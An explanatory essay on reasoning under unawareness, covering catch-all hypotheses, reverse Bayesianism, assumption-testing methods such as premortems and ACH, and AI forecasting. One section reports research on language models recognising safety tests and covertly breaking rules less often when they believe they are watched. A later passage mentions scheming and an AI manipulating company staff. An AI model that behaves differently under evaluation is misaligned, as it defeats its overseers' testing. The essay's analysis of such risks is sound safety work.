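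*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) describes a food inspector who secretly tests five dishes at a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1 percent chance of infection if the kitchen follows the safety rules and a 20 percent chance if it doesn't. All five test positive. If she thought the two hypotheses equally likely beforehand, she should now think the kitchen is more than three million times as likely to be breaking the rules as following them. But even a kitchen that breaks the rules would produce five infected dishes only about once in 3,125 visits. That makes her wonder whether her test strips were contaminated, which would have made five positives certain. If she gives all three hypotheses equal priors, contaminated strips are now 3,125 times as probable as a kitchen that breaks the rules.

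The inspector's first calculation was correct as a comparison of two hypotheses. She would have been mistaken only if she had concluded from it that the kitchen was almost certainly bad.

More evidence cannot add a hypothesis that the reasoner has not considered. In *Reverse Bayesianism* (2010), the economists Karni and Vierø describe how doctors working on the French attempt to build the Panama Canal stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the bowls. A doctor who had never considered that the bowls might spread the disease had in effect given that idea a probability of zero. Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it by other numbers, so this one would remain zero however many patients fell ill.

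### The catch-all hypothesis

In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony suggested adding a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", to the list of hypotheses being compared. It stands for every possibility that nobody has formulated yet, so the list is complete by definition. But using the catch-all in Bayes' rule requires an estimate of how probable the evidence would be if none of the other hypotheses were true.

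Suppose two hypotheses, H1 and H2, have priors of 0.6 and 0.3, which leaves 0.1 for the catch-all. The evidence has a probability of 0.01 under H1 and 0.02 under H2, so each contributes 0.006 to the total. If the evidence has probability x under the catch-all, the catch-all contributes 0.1x, and its new probability is

0.1x / (0.012 + 0.1x)

| Probability of the evidence under the catch-all | H1 | H2 | Catch-all |
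|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 46% | 46% | 8% |
| 0.12 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 10% | 81% |

The same evidence can make the catch-all either very likely or rather unlikely, and the example doesn't determine which. H1 and H2 are specific enough to make predictions, but the catch-all is a mixture of unknown theories in unknown proportions. Some of these theories would make the evidence certain, and others would make it nearly impossible. Shimony thought people should not even give the catch-all a numerical prior.

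The formula is still useful because it shows what the answer depends on. Someone who thinks the evidence would be well over 12 percent likely under some unknown explanation should believe that the true explanation is probably unknown. H1 and H2 are also equally probable in every row, so we can use the evidence to compare them whatever we assume about the catch-all.

The catch-all hypothesis "none of the above" means everything possible except the listed hypotheses. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson question whether people can have any grasp of "everything possible" when they can't describe most of it. They accept that people can entertain catch-alls but see no proof that a rational person must.

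A narrower catch-all is easier to work with. *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) assesses supersymmetry, a proposed theory that gives every known particle a partner. The model also covers grand unification, the idea that three of the known forces are aspects of a single force, and allows it to be true with or without supersymmetry. For each piece of evidence that either idea or the two combined might explain, the model includes a separate hypothesis that some other viable new theory can explain it. A physicist still has to guess how likely such a theory is to exist, but not what it would predict, because the hypothesis specifies that it explains this evidence.

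### Adding a third hypothesis

Now suppose someone proposes H3, a definite explanation under which the evidence had a probability of 0.5. Everyone has already seen the evidence, and applying Bayes' rule again to something already certain doesn't change any probabilities. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that this conflicts with scientific practice. Physicists counted Mercury's orbit as evidence for general relativity, for example, although astronomers had measured its departure from Newtonian predictions decades before Einstein proposed the theory.

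One solution is to go back and take a prior for H3 out of the catch-all, which the philosopher John Earman called "shaving off". If H3 gets half of the catch-all's 0.1, it contributes 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, against 0.006 for each of the others. H3 is then about four times as probable as H1 or H2. Earman was dissatisfied with this, partly because each later theory would start with a smaller prior. If every new theory took half of what was left, the tenth would start below 0.01 percent.

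Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid that problem with what they call open-minded Bayesianism. They keep the catch-all but give it neither a definite prior nor a definite probability for the evidence. When a new hypothesis is added, their rule preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. Applying the rule here requires only a judgment of how large H3's prior would have been relative to H2's. If it would have been a sixth as large, then H3 ends up about four times as probable as H2 (25/6), because the evidence is 25 times as probable under H3. If one of the three hypotheses is true, H3 has a 68 percent chance and the others have 16 percent each.

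Open-minded Bayesians assign probabilities to the known explanations on the condition that one of them is true, so they can say which is best but not how probable it is overall. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this limitation to leave room for new theories. Knowing which explanation is best is often enough for choosing which theory to work on, but not for an inspector deciding whether to close a restaurant. Even if we assign a prior of 0.05 to the catch-all hypothesis that some remaining unknown theory is true, the probability of H3 could be anywhere from 29 to 68 percent, depending on how well the unknown theories would explain the evidence.

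Another weakness is that anyone can invent a hypothesis to fit existing evidence. Given enough evidence, a standard Bayesian whose list of hypotheses includes the truth will predict about as well as someone who knew the truth all along. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded bayesianism* (2022) proves that Wenmackers and Romeijn's version loses this guarantee, because false hypotheses could keep being added, each tailored to the data so far. The proposed repair assumes that past data were exactly as probable under a new hypothesis as the person had thought they were at the time, so the hypothesis gets no credit for fitting them. H3 would then stay at about 5 percent until new evidence arrived. This blocks tailored hypotheses, but it would also stop the food inspector from blaming her strips until she had done another test.

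*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) instead puts every reasonable hypothesis on the list from the start. Each gets a prior of 2^(−K), where K is the length in binary digits of the shortest computer program that describes it. A hypothesis that merely lists the data needs a long program, so its prior is tiny. If H3 takes five more digits to describe than H2, its prior is 1/32 as large, and after the evidence it is slightly less probable than H2. However, no program can calculate K for every hypothesis, and a list that contains the right explanation in principle is little help to someone who hasn't found it.

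| Treatment of H3 | H1 | H2 | H3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-minded Bayesianism | 16% | 16% | 68% |
| No credit for past data | 47% | 47% | 5% |
| Universal prior, H3 five digits longer than H2 | 36% | 36% | 28% |

All the rows assume that one of the three hypotheses is true. They differ mainly in how much credit H3 gets for explaining something people already knew, so readers should ask whether the author of a new explanation devised it before or after seeing the evidence.

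### Reverse Bayesianism

Awareness growth means coming to consider a possibility for the first time. Under Karni and Vierø's rule for it, reverse Bayesianism, the probabilities of all the old possibilities should shrink by the same proportion to make room for the new one, so that the ratios between them stay the same. They chose the name to contrast the rule with ordinary Bayesian updating, in which evidence eliminates some possibilities and the probabilities of the rest grow by the same proportion.

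Their original model has no catch-all. In the example, H1 and H2 each have a probability of 50 percent given the evidence, and they must remain equal when H3 appears. The rule allows 45, 45 and 10 percent, but also 5, 5 and 90. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) point out in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* that the rule does not fully determine the new probabilities, and they propose an extra assumption to narrow them down.

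Keeping the ratios can be wrong. Steele and Stefánsson imagine that you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she had to work late. You conclude that they are having an affair and are not just close friends. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. This new idea makes an affair less likely relative to a close friendship, even though you had already considered both.

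In the running example, if H1 implies that a future experiment will succeed and H2 implies that it will fail, success and failure start out equally likely. If we add H3, which also implies success, and give it a probability of 68 percent, success becomes about five times as likely as failure. H1 and H2 are still equally probable, so the rule holds for the rival theories but fails for their predictions. Similarly, a physicist who took Perry's convecting Earth seriously in 1895 had to give more weight to a very old Earth, which geologists had proposed long before.

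Steele and Stefánsson allow that the rule may be defensible for theories that exclude one another. They reject it as a general requirement, even when awareness grows only by dividing an old possibility more finely. Someone wondering whether a cinema is showing a thriller or a comedy might realise that the difficulty of the film's language matters too. If this person thinks the owner prefers simple language, and that thrillers use it more, a thriller becomes more likely. A defender of the rule could say that the person first becomes aware of the language question, with all probability ratios unchanged, and then learns something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing happens at the second step for the person to learn from.

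Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, describes two cases that look the same on paper but need different answers:

- You are staying in a flat that Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there. You hear singing in the shower and give each of them a 50 percent chance of being the singer. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. It seems right to take probability equally from Bob and the landlord, for instance 40, 40 and 20 percent.
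- You are about to see a fair coin tossed, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. Then you learn that some coins show Stonehenge there instead. Heads should stay at 50 percent, and only the lion should lose probability to Stonehenge.

In both cases, one of two equally probable possibilities is found to have two versions. Before this discovery, "the singer is a tenant" and "the singer is Bob" had the same probability, as did "tails" and "lion". If the rule applied to all these claims, the other tenant and Stonehenge would both have to get probability zero. Mahtani doubts that any formal restriction on the rule can give the right answer in both cases. She attributes this to the attitudes people already have towards possibilities they have never consciously considered. For example, a first-time visitor to a large shared house would be only mildly surprised to meet another tenant,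 while an old friend of the household would be astonished.

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies that awareness growth has two stages. A person must first work out how the new possibility fits among the old ones before extending their probabilities to it. This would explain why the coin and the flat differ, but it moves most of the difficulty into the first stage, where keeping ratios doesn't help.

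Recent work adds more exceptions. Schipper (2025) shows that a person who even slightly doubts their own prior may switch to a different one on becoming aware of something, and so appear to break the rule. The source of a new idea can matter too. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) considers a principal who offers contracts to a better-informed agent, who chooses which possibilities to mention. If a builder tells a client about an unfamiliar kind of ground problem, the client should ask which kinds of builder would gain by mentioning it. The paper therefore applies the rule only to the kinds of agent that the principal cannot rule out.

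The most radical discoveries are the hardest for any updating rule to handle. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) develops a more general version of Bayesian updating and finds that, except in trivial cases, it becomes uninformative when someone discovers a new dimension along which possibilities can differ.

### Estimating how much is missing

One way to set the catch-all's prior is to look at how often people have recently been surprised. Steele and Stefánsson report that the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin proposed basing it on a person's past experience of overlooking things.

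Biologists can solve a version of this problem fairly well. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a rule, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating the chance that the next animal caught will belong to a new species. The estimate is roughly the number of species caught exactly once, divided by the number of animals caught. If 12 of the species among 200 moths turned up only once, the next moth has about a 6 percent chance of belonging to a new species. Engineers could estimate the chance that the next fault will have a new cause in the same way. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) connects such sampling to reverse Bayesianism by identifying when a person who finds a new kind of object should keep the relative probabilities of the familiar kinds unchanged.

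We can sometimes use past records to estimate the chance of an unlisted cause without judging how probable the evidence is under the catch-all hypothesis. Suppose 40 past results were as surprising as the present one under every known explanation, and 30 of them turned out to have an unlisted cause. That suggests about a 75 percent chance of an unlisted cause this time.

These estimates work only if the new case resembles the old ones. An airline's fault records are of little use for predicting faults in an aircraft with a new type of engine. A lack of surprises can also mean that nobody is finding the errors. A biologist in 1950 who looked for recent surprises about the number of human chromosomes would have found almost none, although the accepted count was wrong.

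A discovery does not always leave less to discover. In *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014), Karni and Vierø note that mapping the Earth left fewer regions unknown, but discovering atoms and the structure of DNA raised new questions and increased scientists' sense of how much they didn't know. Their model therefore lets the probability of further surprises rise, fall or stay the same after a discovery.

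### Unknown consequences and the ranking of actions

People who can't list every explanation usually can't list every consequence of an action either. Karni and Vierø's later model includes a "none of the above" outcome, whose value is low for someone who fears the unknown and high for someone excited by it. They describe a choice between an established drug and a newly approved one that worked better in tests, where either may have unforeseen side effects. A cautious patient might reasonably choose the older drug, since people have taken it for longer.

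That choice is manageable because experience with the older drug limits how bad its unknown effects are likely to be. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, considers people who want to do the most good for everyone, including people in the far future. They can't conceive of many of the futures that matter to them, so they can't calculate an action's expected value, the average of its possible results weighted by probability. DiGiovanni argues that they can't fall back on an overall intuition that one action is better either, because nobody has reason to think such intuitions account for the unknown effects precisely enough. He concludes that these altruists have no grounds for ranking one strategy above another by its total consequences.

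Suppose the foreseeable effects of action A are 10 units better than those of action B. If the unforeseen effects favour neither action on average, A is better by 10. But if we know only that they average somewhere between 1,000 units in A's favour and 1,000 in B's, the overall difference lies between +1,010 and −990, and we can't rank the two. The ranking therefore depends on whether ignorance justifies treating the unknown effects as cancelling out. Treating them this way is plausible for dropping a pencil but less so for a large programme that changes institutions or technology, because its side effects may be mostly good or mostly bad for reasons nobody has identified.

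In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held a *Cluelessness Critiques Week* on DiGiovanni's argument. He holds that to prefer one action over another for its consequences, we must expect that idealised versions of ourselves who could weigh every consequence would prefer it too. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* replies that we might predict what they would prefer without weighing the consequences ourselves, much as a patient trusts a doctor. But the patient can find out how the doctor's earlier patients fared, while nobody has a record of which actions turned out best over thousands of years.

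*The Cluelessness Horizon Argument* starts from impartial motives and defends a more limited kind of rationality. Other critics accept that our understanding is sometimes too crude to support a best guess, but object that DiGiovanni doesn't clearly distinguish those cases from ordinary ones. They add that a person could surely know which action does more good in at least some contrived situations. If so, the conclusion can't hold for every possible choice, although it might still hold for most real ones.

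In *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (October 2025), DiGiovanni also proposes a way to act despite the problem, which is roughly to set aside the standards that give no verdict and act on those that do. A person might then choose a medical charity because it will help patients this year, without claiming that it makes the whole future better. His argument does not support doing nothing, since inaction has unforeseen consequences too.

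## Methods for finding and testing assumptions before acting

People who have to act before anyone has thought of every possibility can still look for the assumptions their plan depends on, work out which ones might fail, and decide what to do if one does. Planners, intelligence analysts and psychologists have developed several methods for this. Most are easy to use, but there is little evidence that they uncover false assumptions people would otherwise have missed.

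### Listing what an argument needs

Dewar's Assumption-Based Planning is the most complete of these methods. It needs little change to work for arguments:

1. Write out the argument, with its conclusion and every stated premise.
2. List whatever else has to be true for the premises to hold and the conclusion to follow.
3. Suppose that each item on the list is false, and ask whether the conclusion survives. If it doesn't, the item is load-bearing.
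4. Choose a time horizon, and mark the load-bearing items that could plausibly fail before then.
5. For each marked item, choose signposts, which are observable events that would warn that the assumption is failing.
6. Decide what to do now, either to keep the assumption true or to be ready if it fails.

Dewar and his colleagues tried the method on a draft of future US Army doctrine in the early 1990s. They read the documents, interviewed the drafters and agreed on 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and eight implicit. One was that the Army would fight alongside other countries' forces. This assumption was not load-bearing, because the Army would operate in much the same way if it fought alone. Another was that the Army's long-range weapons would be effective. If they weren't, the doctrine would have serious problems. Of the nine assumptions that Dewar's team published as examples, only the implicit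 ones were arguably load-bearing.

Dewar advises looking for implicit assumptions in statements that reflect a real choice. "We will stress offensive operations" is useful because a sensible army might do the opposite, so we can ask what the planners must believe to prefer attack. "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" reveals little, because no army would plan to produce bad ones. Dewar also warns about judgements that have come to be treated as facts. "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" was based on indirect counts, though it sounds like a fact.

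The time horizon matters because almost any assumption will fail eventually. Planners only need to identify plausible events that would break an assumption within that horizon, not predict what will happen. They can still wrongly dismiss such an event, as the Swiss watch industry did in Dewar's example. It developed an early electronic watch, treated it as a curiosity, and then lost its lead to Japanese companies.

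Planners leave some assumptions off the list because nobody wants to discuss them. One unstated assumption in the draft doctrine was that the United States would still have a separate army in 15 years, which is awkward for an army's own planners to question. Dewar recommends reviewing such assumptions from time to time, in private if necessary. He also admits that planners can never know they have found every important assumption, though repeating the exercise should uncover more.

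### Questions that bring assumptions to mind

Writing a list works only if the right items come to mind, and several other methods are mainly ways of prompting them.

The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a manual for intelligence analysts, describes a Key Assumptions Check. An analyst writes down the current judgement and the premises it depends on, both stated and unstated. For each premise, the analyst asks why it must be true, how confident to be in it, what would undermine it, and whether it used to be true but may no longer be. The last question helps analysts find assumptions that people once stated and have since forgotten.

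In October 2002, while a sniper was killing people around Washington, much of the public search was for a lone white man in a white van. Police eventually arrested two Black men who had been travelling in a blue car. Witnesses had reported white vans near some of the shootings, but white vans are common, and people who have heard one such report will notice more of them. Asking why the sniper must be in a van would have shown that the evidence was weak.

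The psychologist Gary Klein popularised another method, the premortem, in 2007. A leader tells the team to imagine that the plan has already failed badly. Working alone, each person writes down reasons for the failure. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time until they have shared them all. *The premortem*, a review of the method, describes one of Klein's cases, a military project to develop software for planning air campaigns. A team member who had said nothing until then pointed out that the software wouldn't run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers turned out to have a shortcut that would fix this, but they had been reluctant to mention it.

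In Klein's example, the team already had the information, and the premortem made it acceptable for someone to share it. A premortem would also have helped with the human chromosome count, since some researchers had counted 46 but kept quiet. It is less likely to help when nobody on the team has thought of the problem.

After identifying an assumption, people still have to judge the evidence for it fairly. In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a method called considering the opposite. People using it ask whether they would have judged a piece of evidence the same way if it had supported the other conclusion.

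### Do these methods work?

Lord, Lepper and Preston gave students who supported or opposed the death penalty two studies of whether it deters murder, one finding that it does and one finding that it doesn't. Students who received no special instructions thought the study that agreed with them was better, and they came away with stronger views. Telling students to be as objective and unbiased as possible didn't help, but telling them to consider the opposite removed the effect. This is good evidence that a specific question works better than a general resolution to be fair. But the students already knew which claim they were judging, so the experiment doesn't show that considering the opposite helps people find assumptions they haven't noticed.

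The best-known evidence for the premortem is weaker than its reputation suggests. Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying reasons for it. According to *The premortem*, the 1989 experiment he cited found only that people gave about 30 percent more reasons, and the experimenters didn't assess whether the reasons were good.

Later experiments tested the premortem more directly. In 2010 Elizabeth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 university students to evaluate a lockdown plan for an H1N1 influenza outbreak, using one of several methods. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or only cons did. After the students suggested improvements, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) also found that the exercise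 reduced confidence when 53 students assessed a plan for responding to a cyberattack. In a second experiment, with 43 students, confidence did not fall significantly more among people who did the exercise in groups than among those who did it alone.

Lower confidence is an improvement only for people who were too confident. Finding more of the real risks would be better evidence that premortems help. Gallop and colleagues tested for this in a 2016 experiment with 101 experienced programme managers and engineers. Teams had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. The plan came from a real project, so the experimenters knew which serious problems its original managers had missed. Premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible than brainstorming teams did, according to judges who didn't know which method each team had used. The premortem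 teams also found more of the problems the original managers had missed.

In timed field exercises, teams of army cadets committed fewer fouls when they used a premortem than when they used the standard military review, and they took no longer to plan. But *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports a side effect. In four studies with a total of 2,345 participants, people made predictions about sports or set themselves goals. Those who did a premortem were less confident than those who imagined success, but they were more likely to blame their imagined failure on things they couldn't control, such as luck or the weather. They did no more than the others to improve their results. A premortem leader could reduce this problem by asking for causes of failure that the team could control.

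Intelligence agencies have used structured methods on a much larger scale. The United States made them compulsory by law in 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) is one of the most widely taught. An analyst makes a table with the hypotheses along the top and the evidence down the side, and scores how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, from −2 to +2. The analyst then adds up only the negative scores and prefers the hypothesis whose total is closest to zero. By this rule, a hypothesis that scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 loses to one that scores 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1, even though most of the evidence strongly favours the first.

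*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on 50 British intelligence analysts. A randomly chosen half learned and used ACH, while the others used any method they liked and were trained afterwards. Every analyst estimated the probability that a detained man belonged to each of four tribes, given the size of each tribe and 12 facts about him. The analysts who used ACH were better at judging which facts were informative, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate.

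Mandel and colleagues then adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up to 100 percent, and averaged the results across analysts. These two simple calculations reduced the average error by 61 percent and helped much more than the training.

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined how the same 50 analysts had worked. About 80 percent of the analysts without ACH training had drawn up a similar table, and most of those with the training ignored the rule about counting only negative scores. The groups' methods therefore overlapped, so the experiment is better evidence against the training than against the method. It also reveals little about hidden assumptions, because the analysts received a complete list of hypotheses and reliable figures for all the evidence.

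A more favourable 2017 review by Stephen Coulthart concluded that ACH had a highly credible evidence base. Mandel and colleagues reject this because the earlier studies were small, often lacked a proper control group, and almost never measured accuracy. I think they are right. In a later trial with 191 law students, ACH made no difference to which evidence the students looked for or how guilty they thought a suspect was.

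Evidence from everyday intelligence work is also limited. RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* compared a small sample of intelligence reports and found that those using structured methods considered a broader range of possible outcomes. But better analysts may have been more likely to use the methods, and some reports that used them still left their key assumptions unclear. *Teaching Structured Analytic Techniques across Nations* (2025) adds that NATO countries teach and apply the methods differently, so a result from one agency may not hold in another.

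None of these experiments tested the Key Assumptions Check or Assumption-Based Planning. Dewar says that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works, and he counts his own as a success because planners find it useful. That is a weak test, since people can believe a method helps them when it doesn't. Still, a planner who spends a few hours on one of these methods and finds an important false assumption has gained a lot. But it would be a mistake to become more confident in an argument just because someone has put it through one of these exercises.

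### An AI model that recognises a test

AI developers test their models before release. If the model does nothing dangerous in the tests, they may conclude that it won't do anything dangerous afterwards. For this conclusion to follow, several things have to be true:

- The tests cover the situations that users will create.
- The people or programs that grade the tests recognise dangerous behaviour when it occurs.
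- The developer releases the same model that it tested.
- The model behaves the same way in a test as it would in ordinary use.

The argument depends on all four assumptions, but the last has an unusual weakness. Unlike a bridge under inspection, a language model might detect that it is being tested and behave differently until the test ends.

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, measured this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can count how often that reasoning mentions that the model may be in a test. In one experimental training run, the rate rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent. The researchers also found evidence that recognising a test changed what models did. Models broke rules covertly less often when they believed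 they were in a test than when they believed they weren't.

Other work from 2025 also supports this. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al.) tested whether models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. Later that year, Anthropic suppressed signals inside its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were linked to recognising tests, and the model misbehaved more often in some tests.

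Developers have since replaced all these models, so the measurements show that the assumption can fail but not how often it fails now. The average rate may also be a poor measure of the danger. If a model recognises a random fifth of its tests, the other four-fifths will still reveal how it behaves. But if it recognises mainly the tests for the most dangerous behaviour, perhaps because their scenarios are contrived, its results on those tests will look reassuring even though they are the least reliable.

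Dewar says a signpost should be unambiguous and should not be the product of a deliberate attempt to mislead. That is a demanding standard here, because the model itself may produce the misleading evidence. A developer could choose signposts like these before testing starts:

| Signpost | What it would suggest | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model's reasoning mentions a test in more than 5 percent of safety tests | The tests are easy to recognise | A model may recognise a test without writing so |
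| Misbehaviour increases when researchers make the tests more realistic | The model was behaving better because it recognised the tests | The realistic tests may also be harder |
| Misbehaviour increases when researchers suppress internal signals linked to recognising tests | Recognition was affecting behaviour | Suppressing the signals may affect other behaviour too |
| Monitors find dangerous behaviour in real use that the tests had missed | The assumption has already failed for some behaviour | The warning comes after release |

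The 5 percent threshold is only an example, but choosing a figure in advance matters. Without one, a team under pressure to release can explain away 8 percent this year and 15 percent the next.

The developer can also take what Dewar calls shaping actions, which are meant to make an assumption hold or fail, such as building tests from records of real use. Hedging actions prepare the organisation for the assumption's failure. The developer might release the model to a small group first, limit what it can do on its own, and keep the ability to withdraw it. To choose hedges, Dewar recommends imagining in detail a world where the assumption has already failed and working out what the organisation would wish it had done. This is similar to a premortem but concentrates on one assumption.

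### Falsehoods that do no harm

Safety arguments for AI systems contain many statements that are not strictly true, and rejecting an argument for every one of them would be as unreasonable as rejecting all physics that ignores air resistance. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a way to sort such statements in safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

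Barrett and colleagues take the term "felicitous falsehood" from the philosopher Catherine Elgin for a deliberate simplification that helps people understand something and is true enough for the decision. A useful assumption is something people accept in order to reason or decide, and it may or may not be true. A defeater is a specific doubt that, if correct, would undermine a claim.

Treating an AI agent as if it were a disloyal employee could be a felicitous falsehood, a simplification that is useful though untrue. The comparison draws attention to what the agent could reach and who would notice. "The model behaves the same way in tests and in use" is an assumption, and "the model recognises the tests" is a defeater for it. Sorting these items matters because reviewers check each kind differently. They ask whether a simplification is accurate enough, whether there is evidence for an assumption,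 and whether anyone has answered a defeater.

Barrett and colleagues also list questions for spotting arguments that hold together only because they leave out awkward facts. Reviewers ask, for instance, whether the argument explains away anomalies too easily and whether it works only because it draws the system's boundary too narrowly. The decision-maker must also record what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it.

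A small team tried the method for 12 weeks on a fictional company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people and wants to use Google's Gemini 2.5 to write their software. The team considered mistakes and scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims of its own. It hoped to reuse a safety case that Google DeepMind had written, but two of that case's assumptions didn't fit RobotCorp. The case covered use inside Google, under Google's oversight, and it dealt only with severe harm, which an earlier review took to mean more than $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million.

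The team found further gaps by comparing its own argument with official guidance on disloyal employees. The argument had left out, for example, the possibility that an AI system might manipulate the company's staff. In the end, the team changed the company's decision from whether to deploy the coding agent to whether to pay for more controls and evidence first.

The findings are useful, but the trial had no comparison group, so an ordinary safety review might have found the same problems. The person who devised the method also helped run the trial. The team designed tests of whether a decision-maker understands a safety case, but nobody took them.

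### When to hedge

RobotCorp's choice to gather more evidence was a hedge, and hedges cost something. Suppose a developer believes its model is safe. Releasing it widely is worth +10 if this is true and −40 if it is false. Releasing it to a small group is worth +6 if the model is safe and −5 if it isn't, because fewer people benefit but the developer can limit the damage. Not releasing it is worth 0. If p is the developer's confidence that the model is safe, the expected results are

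Wide release: 10p − 40(1 − p) = 50p − 40

Limited release: 6p − 5(1 − p) = 11p − 5

The two are equal when p is 35/39, or about 90 percent, so the developer should release widely only above that point. Below about 45 percent, even the limited release is worse than no release.

| Confidence that the model is safe | Wide release | Limited release |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −20 | −0.6 |
| 80% | 0 | 3.8 |
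| 90% | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 95% | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| 99% | 9.5 | 5.9 |

If the developer is 80 percent confident that the model is safe, it should still hedge. The confidence needed for a wide release depends mostly on how bad a failure would be. If the harm from widely releasing a dangerous model were 400 instead of 40, the developer would need to be about 99 percent confident. The confidence figure has to account for both the uncertainty stated in the safety argument and the chance that the argument itself is flawed.

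Hedging lowers the developer's payoff by 4 whenever the model turns out to be safe. At 95 percent confidence, a developer that always hedges gives up about 2 per decision on average. An organisation with dozens of vulnerable assumptions doesn't have the resources to hedge against all of them, so Dewar wants planners to identify the options and leaders to choose among them.

People often can't agree on how likely an assumption is to hold. RAND researchers developed robust decision making for such cases. Analysts use a computer model to test each strategy under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, identify the combinations in which it does badly, and look for a strategy that does acceptably in most of the combinations tested. This can also reveal assumptions that are dangerous only in combination. RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* describes using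 the method to find a mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies for reducing greenhouse gas emissions.

Analysts often compare strategies by their regret, which is how much worse a strategy does than the best choice for the same future. In the release example, the greatest regret is 40 for a wide release, 5 for a limited one and 10 for no release, so the limited release looks best. But someone who looked only at the greatest regret would choose the limited release even if they were 99.9 percent sure the model was safe. Running more combinations also can't correct an omission they all share, such as Kelvin's neglect of convection.

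The developer can also wait for more evidence, and how long to wait depends on what that evidence could reveal. Suppose the developer is 80 percent confident that its model is safe, and a safe model always passes the tests. If the tests catch 95 percent of dangerous models, a pass raises confidence to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05), or about 99 percent, and the developer can release widely. If dangerous models usually recognise the tests and only 30 percent fail them, a pass raises confidence to about 85 percent, and the developer should still hedge.

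With no further tests, the developer's best choice is a limited release, which has an expected result of 3.8. Waiting for the tests that the model can't recognise, which catch 95 percent of dangerous models, raises the expected result by 3.8, to 7.6. Tests that the model can usually recognise catch only 30 percent and raise it by 0.3, to 4.1. If each month of delay lowers the expected result by 1, it is worth waiting almost four months for the first kind of test but only about nine days for the second.

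## Assumptions in forecasts of AI progress

How long a developer can wait for better tests depends partly on how soon more capable models will arrive. Forecasters usually predict this by extending a trend or naming an obstacle, and both methods assume that some condition will not change. That assumption is easier to identify in an old forecast.

### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

In 1972 James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician best known for his work on fluids, surveyed artificial intelligence to help Britain's Science Research Council decide what research to fund. He was new to the field and spent two months on the survey. It opens the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), which also contains replies from researchers.

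Lighthill blamed the field's disappointments mainly on the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of ways to combine pieces of knowledge grows much faster than the number of pieces. In chess, if every position allows 30 moves, a program that looks six moves ahead has 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences to consider. A computer a thousand times faster could look only two moves further. Programs did well only when people had supplied detailed knowledge of the problem, such as a formula for judging chess positions, and even then the best chess programs played like experienced amateurs. Lighthill reported that people who had studied this work generally thought it unrealistic to expect a general system that could learn to handle a large body of knowledge before the end of the twentieth century.

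Lighthill's argument has the unstated premise that only people can supply the knowledge that keeps the search small. He thought machine recognition of handwriting was completely out of reach, but in the 1990s American banks read cheques with a neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained on samples of handwriting. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting from only the rules, and beat the best conventional program while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. AlphaZero still faced the combinatorial explosion, but it had learned from its own games which moves to ignore.

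Lighthill correctly predicted that nobody would build such a general system before 2000, and he refused to speculate beyond that date. His premise was false, but it didn't fail soon enough to make his forecast wrong.

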